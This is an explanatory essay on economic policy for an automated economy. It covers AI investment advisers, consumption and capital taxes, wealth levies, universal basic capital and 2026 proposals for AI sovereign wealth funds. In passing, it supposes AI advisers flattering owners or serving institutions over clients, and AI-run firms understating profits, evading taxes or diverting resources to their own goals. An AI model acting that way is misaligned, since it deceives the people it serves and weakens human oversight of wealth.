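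This is plausible if extra resources soon stop making a message more persuasive. It also requires people to come across both sides. An assistant that chose someone's news as well as their shopping could make sure they saw only one side.

### Would loyal advisers be enough?

Davidson's answer to most of these problems is that AI systems could invest for people, much as venture capitalists invest for clients today, so people would not have to understand the economy themselves. He thinks this would fail only if the AI systems were "fairly egregious" in pursuing the wrong aims.

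Loyal advisers could find promising start-ups for owners, notice when managers were hoarding cash, vote the owners' shares and warn them about misleading advertisements. They would also remove the advantage that new industrialists had over the aristocracy. If aristocrats had owned 80% of the capital, and 80% of the engineers and entrepreneurs had worked only to enrich them, the aristocrats would probably have kept their position.

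The answer assumes that AI advisers serve the individual owners. A pension fund's AI system might instead serve the fund's interests over the teacher's. Kulveit expects this to be normal, since large institutions already pursue their own interests and the people nominally in charge often end up serving the institution. Davidson asks why those people would not foresee this and change the system's goals. A chief executive might manage that, but a pensioner with 0.001 per cent of the fund could not.

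It also assumes that good advice reaches everyone. Trammell and Patel expect people who spend the same amount on AI investment advice to get the same quality. But the cost of managing a portfolio may rise much more slowly than its value. Large investors could then afford better advice for each dollar they invested, and would earn higher returns. Advisers also could not buy shares that the law barred their clients from buying or that a company's founders refused to sell them, or make a court enforce a claim the government wanted it to ignore.

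People would also have to listen to good advice. Someone replying to Davidson asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today when better ones are available. An owner who dislikes being told that an investment is foolish might switch to an AI assistant that praises it.

The most doubtful assumption is that loyal advisers can perform nearly as well as less trustworthy ones. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects a large trade-off between safety and performance, so that competition would stop people from using trustworthy systems even if researchers knew how to build them. The earlier table shows the possible effect. If a loyal adviser earned 18% a year while less trustworthy ones earned 20%, its clients would fall behind as much as if they had lost a tenth of their return. After 30 years they would be 143 times richer, but their share of all wealth would have fallen by two-fifths.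 Clients who cared mainly about living well could accept that, but those who wanted to keep their influence would be tempted to switch to an adviser they could not trust.

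## Taxes and ownership rules that could protect human purchasing power

Small investors could fall behind even with loyal advisers, and people without capital would have nothing for an adviser to invest. Governments could help both groups by giving everyone a stake in the automated economy, or by taxing it and sharing out the revenue. For people to remain important customers, their purchasing power must grow about as fast as the economy, which is harder to achieve than keeping them out of poverty.

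A fixed cash payment does not give people a lasting share of a growing economy. Suppose a government pays out 20 units a year when the economy produces 100, and output then grows by 10% a year. After 30 years, output is about 1,745, and the payment has fallen from 20% of output to 1.1%. Raising the payment in line with prices would preserve what it buys but not its share of the economy.

In a survey of policies for sharing the gains from AI, Growiec and colleagues suggest linking a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) to income from capital. If capital receives half of output at the start, the 20-unit payment is 40% of capital income. Suppose the law keeps the payment at 40% of capital income while automation raises capital's share of output to 95%. After 30 years, the payment is about 663 units, or 38% of output.

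### From taxing wages to taxing capital

Protecting human purchasing power would need funding, and today's main tax base would be disappearing. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes two stages. In the first, AI systems do most of the work but people still do the consuming. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption.

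Taxes on wages fail in the first stage. In their model, the most that such a tax can raise, as a fraction of output, is

s / (1 + e × s)

where s is labour's share of income and e measures how much people cut their working hours when take-home pay falls. If e is 0.5 and labour's share is 50%, the maximum is 40% of output. If labour's share is 5%, the maximum is just under 5%.

Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing consumption, because a constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 20% by investing it for a year. A 100% sales tax raises the price of a $1 item to $2, so the money buys 50 items now or 60 next year, and waiting still brings 20% more. If the government instead takes half of the return, the money buys 100 items now or 110 next year, and waiting brings only 10% more.

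In an economy without wages, a government could in theory make everyone's consumption almost equal by taxing consumption at an extremely high rate and paying out the revenue in equal amounts. But people would evade the tax or make at home what they used to buy. Trammell and Patel add that the rich might postpone their purchases if they expected a later government to cut the rate. Where such problems limit the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on capital income is worthwhile even though it slows growth.

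The rate a consumption tax needs also depends on how much of output is consumed. The United States raises about 25% of GDP in taxes, and Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to raise that much by itself. By the same arithmetic, the rate would have to be 125% if consumption fell to 20% of output.

This is why capital taxes become the main tool in the second stage. That stage could arrive even if AI systems owned nothing. For example, a few people might own the AI industry, already have nearly everything they want and reinvest the rest of their income.

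Korinek and Lockwood model the extreme case, in which an AI system owns all the capital. Each year it uses some of its resources for its own goals, and the government cannot tax those resources. The government takes a fraction of what remains and gives it to people, and the rest becomes next year's capital. A higher tax rate gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later.

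In the simplest version, the best rate equals people's yearly impatience, which economists commonly put at about 4%. If people care more about having enough soon than about being very rich later, the best rate is about 11%. Suppose the AI system starts with 100 units and has 120 after production and its own spending. At 4%, people receive 4.8 units in the first year and capital grows by 15.2% a year. At 11%, they receive about 12.7 units in the first year and capital grows by 7.3% a year. After about 14 years, the lower rate gives people more each year.

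Either rate passes the test, because people receive a constant fraction of a growing total. But this assumes that the AI system pays its taxes and doesn't divert more to its own goals when the rate goes up. The tax on AI capital would also have to cover the ordinary return on investment, so governments would have to change how they tax companies. Corporate income tax already applies to legal entities that aren't people, but it exempts much of that return by letting firms deduct depreciation and interest.

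### Which payments keep pace

Under a capital tax, a few people could still own nearly everything while everyone else lived on the revenue. Universal basic capital would instead give everyone a share of the assets. One plan in the survey by Growiec and colleagues would have large firms transfer some of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Another idea is to base each firm's contribution on its domestic sales, so that moving abroad would not reduce it.

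Growiec and colleagues find that universal basic capital and a basic income funded by capital taxes can reduce income inequality by similar amounts. They expect basic capital to be more durable because it grows automatically with the capital stock, whereas a capital tax gives owners a reason to hide assets and to lobby for payments that grow more slowly. But basic capital works only if people cannot sell their stakes or accumulate other people's, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

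Korinek and Lockwood value such stakes as a form of insurance. The shares should pay more if AI replaces workers, when wages and the taxes on them fall. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares pay little, but people still have their wages.

A token tax, a charge on what AI models generate, does worst in the survey. Suppose output is 100, of which physical capital (including compute and robots) earns 60, AI software 20 and workers 20. A 50% tax on software income raises 10, and a 10% tax on capital income raises 6. If output later grows to 1,000, with capital earning 980 and software and workers 10 each, the software tax raises 5 and the capital tax raises 98.

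That result depends on the assumption by Growiec and colleagues that hardware, not software, is the bottleneck. If a few companies kept the best models to themselves and charged far more than their costs, software could keep a large share and a token tax would continue to raise money. Korinek and Lockwood think AI markets may well be concentrated enough to produce such excess profits. They would tax these profits heavily, because firms would have made the same investments for a smaller profit.

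The survey treats compute taxes as capital taxes and rates them favourably. Korinek and Lockwood would use them mainly in the second stage, because in the first stage they discourage firms from building data centres that serve people. The views differ partly because Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out how owners respond to taxes. Korinek and Lockwood would accept a token tax earlier if only final consumers paid it, since it would then be a consumption tax on AI services.

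The AI Futures Project proposes that the state cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and share out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues consider this equivalent to a capital tax that pays for a basic income, but harder to evade because firms pay before they build.

| Policy | What the payments grow with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cash payment | Nothing | Shrinks relative to output |
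| Consumption tax | Human consumption | Misses reinvested income and AI systems' own purchases |
| Capital tax | Capital income | Owners can move assets abroad |
| Compute tax | The stock of chips and data centres | Discourages useful investment |
| Token tax | Income from AI software | Fades if software becomes cheap |
| Universal basic capital | The companies whose shares people hold | Misses companies that contribute no shares |

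The last weakness, which index funds share, is that stakes in today's firms would not include companies founded later, so every new large firm would have to contribute too. In a dual economy, where AI systems own their own capital, stakes in human-owned companies would grow only as fast as the human part of the economy.

### A levy on the fastest-growing fortune

A government could also stop any one owner's wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. Trammell and Patel favour a high, progressive tax on capital. To work, the tax would have to slow the growth of the persistent saver described earlier to everyone else's rate. That saver, who could be a family, a foundation or an AI-run company, gets 19% richer each year while everyone else gets 10% richer.

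If the owner starts the year with 100 units, it ends with 119. To limit the owner's wealth growth to 10%, the government must take 9 units, or about 7.6% of the 119. An annual levy of 7.6% on year-end wealth therefore keeps the owner's share of all wealth constant.

The levy can be smaller if people invest the revenue instead of spending it. Suppose everyone else together also starts with 100 units. If they spend the 9 units, both sides end the year with 110. If they invest the revenue, a levy of 4.5 units, or 3.8%, is enough to leave both sides with 114.5, and total wealth grows as much as it would have without the levy. Trammell and Patel warn that spending the revenue would slow growth more than it does today, because growth in an automated economy would depend directly on how much people save.

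The levy works only on wealth the government can reach. If the owner holds half its wealth abroad and the levy applies only to the other half, its total wealth grows by about 14.5% a year. Its wealth relative to everyone else's then doubles about every 17 years, compared with every 9 years without a levy. To bring the owner's growth rate back to 10%, the government would have to charge 15% on the half still in the country, which would give the owner more reason to move that half abroad too.

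Trammell and Patel expect capital to move more easily after full automation. Owners can shift capital overseas by building their next factory there, without moving existing ones. Suppose an owner has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. If the owner's total wealth grows by 5% a year, the low-tax country will hold twice as much of it as the other after about eight years. At 19% growth, this takes less than two and a half years. Robot factories would also not need a local workforce, and some might operate in international waters or in space.

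Countries could agree on a common tax, but each would gain by undercutting the others. Today governments can pressure a tax haven because its economy is small. In an automated world, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others and ignore their sanctions. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, though they call this hope "tenuous".

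Relabelling is harder to prevent than flight. In the example, the owner earns 20 units and spends 1 on itself, which leaves the 119. If it also charges 10 units of spending on its own projects to its companies as business costs, it has 109 before the levy and about 101 afterwards. The owner no longer outgrows everyone else, but it has used 11 units for its own purposes instead of 1, and the levy raises 8.2 units instead of 9. A tax on consumption or profits would miss the 10 relabelled units. The levy can therefore limit how much an owner accumulates, but not how much it spends on itself through its companies.

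### Giving everyone capital and limiting what they withdraw

Redistribution would be more secure if people didn't need a new payment from the government every year. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests giving everyone money from taxes on AI and legally requiring them to invest it in the market. To keep the income self-sustaining, people could withdraw only what their investments earned each year, and Davidson would want a strong cultural norm against spending more.

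The rule on withdrawals would stop people from spending capital that they could not rebuild without wages. Trammell and Patel suggest that a maximum spending rate might be necessary for the same reason. But people would also be unable to draw on their own capital in an emergency.

But people who spend all the income from their capital would receive a shrinking share of a growing economy. If someone has 100 units and earns 20% a year, withdrawing all 20 each year keeps the capital at 100 and the income at 20. If the economy grows by 10% a year, that income shrinks relative to the economy, as a fixed cash payment would. Someone who withdraws 10 units and reinvests the other 10 can raise their spending by 10% a year. Their spending overtakes the first person's after about seven years and reaches 174 units in year 30. The law should therefore limit withdrawals to the return minus the economy's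 growth rate.

People who lived only on dividends might follow this rule without trying, because companies usually keep part of their profits to grow. But if managers kept all the profits, those people would have nothing to live on. A law could require companies to pay out, say, half their profits, and shareholders could then decide whether to reinvest the money. But companies with the best projects would have to raise more money from outside, and an AI manager could report lower profits by spending more on the business. The law would also do nothing for people without shares.

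Trammell and Patel also consider a minimum spending rate for the rich, like the one American foundations already face. If an owner with 100 units earned 20 and had to spend 10, their wealth would grow by 10% a year, just as under the levy. Such a rule is simple, and politicians wouldn't have to call it a tax. But the owner would choose what to buy, while the levy would give other people money to spend. Trammell and Patel note that some owners might meet the requirement with "spending" that was really investment, such as research.

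Davidson broadly favours rules that require human ownership. These rules address the separate danger that AI systems will build up wealth of their own. They would still allow one billionaire to own every company, and they would not require owners to know what their companies were doing.

A strict law requiring every AI-run organisation to have an owner could do harm, because it would ban non-profits, which have no owners. Korinek and Lockwood describe a non-profit AI system that spends nothing on goals of its own, gives people a constant fraction of its resources each year and reinvests the rest. Such a system might serve people better than private shareholders would.

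### Laws, funds and bills in 2025 and 2026

The most ambitious American proposal, Senator Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, resembles universal basic capital. Introduced on 18 June 2026, it would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026). In a speech quoted by Thomson Reuters, Sanders called the stock "far more valuable" than the profits.

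The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office. Paying out 5% a year would give every American a little over $1,000. Large companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public received shares in the AI part. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt Americans.

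The payments would come to about $350 billion a year, or 1.6% of American consumer spending. Replacing the $16 trillion that employees now receive in pay and benefits would take a fund about 46 times as large. The fund might grow that large if AI companies came to dominate the economy, but the tax is a one-time transfer, so the fund would own no shares in companies founded later unless it bought them.

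The fund's share of AI wealth could also shrink if private owners reinvest more of their returns. If AI shares return 20% a year, a fund that pays out 5% of its value each year grows by about 15%, while the holdings of private owners who spend only 1% grow by 19%. If each side begins with half the shares' value, the fund's part falls to about 26% after 30 years. Its payments would still be 66 times as large as at the start, so people would be much richer.

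Mollenkamp thought in June 2026, before the midterm elections, that the bill was unlikely to become law under the Republicans. Companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional if it passed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

The Trump administration has instead discussed voluntary stakes in AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, first pitched the idea to the administration in 2025, according to Quartz. AI companies would donate shares to a public fund that would pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI has also called for such a fund in a policy report, according to The Statesman's *Why the US government could soon own stock*. By July 2026, the company was in early talks about giving the government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing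 Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Officials have also considered putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

Stakes of this size would do little for households. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a $60 billion stake, 2% of a company worth $3 trillion. If the government paid out 5% of that stake each year, every American would receive about $9 a year.

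Axios also points out that a stake gives the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the plans, argues that a government with shares in the leading firms would protect them from competitors and weaken innovation. People could then face higher prices and fewer new products, even as they received dividends. Giving the public shares in a broad index of companies would reduce this problem, because the government would gain less from favouring any one of them.

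Britain launched a £500 million public venture fund for AI in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, its aim is to support British start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI. The American government has taken stakes in companies in other industries, such as semiconductors and critical minerals, mostly to support those industries. These investments show that governments are willing to own shares in technology companies, but none was set up to replace household income.

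### A state that may need its citizens less

All these policies need a government that keeps enforcing them. Trammell and Patel discuss an old argument that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. If AI takes that economic power away, people may lose their political power too.

Trammell and Patel reply that redistribution should become easier for as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their income as a reward for hard work, and voters tend to see inequality from inherited capital as less fair than inequality from wages. They compare political power to physical fitness, which people once got from their work. When work became less physical, people who wanted to stay fit had to exercise on purpose. Societies could likewise set out to keep power widely shared.

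The gym comparison leaves out opponents. Nobody loses when a neighbour goes to the gym, but the people who control the state and the AI companies would lose if everyone else kept their own power. So the reply is convincing for a democracy that still works, but much less so for one that has already begun to fail.

Davidson's endowment partly addresses this problem because it is meant to keep people from depending on new redistribution every year. A government can let an annual payment lapse by doing nothing, but to take away people's capital it has to seize property they already own. Kulveit's objection that property depends on the state still applies, and a government that no longer feared its citizens could seize their capital.

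It would therefore matter who holds the shares, as well as how much the shares pay. The commission in Sanders's bill would control half the votes in the largest AI companies, so a president and Senate that were no longer accountable to voters would gain enormous economic power. Individual accounts would leave fewer votes for officials to capture, though small shareholders rarely coordinate theirs. Either system would be easier to establish while governments still depend on people's work and taxes, because people could withhold both.
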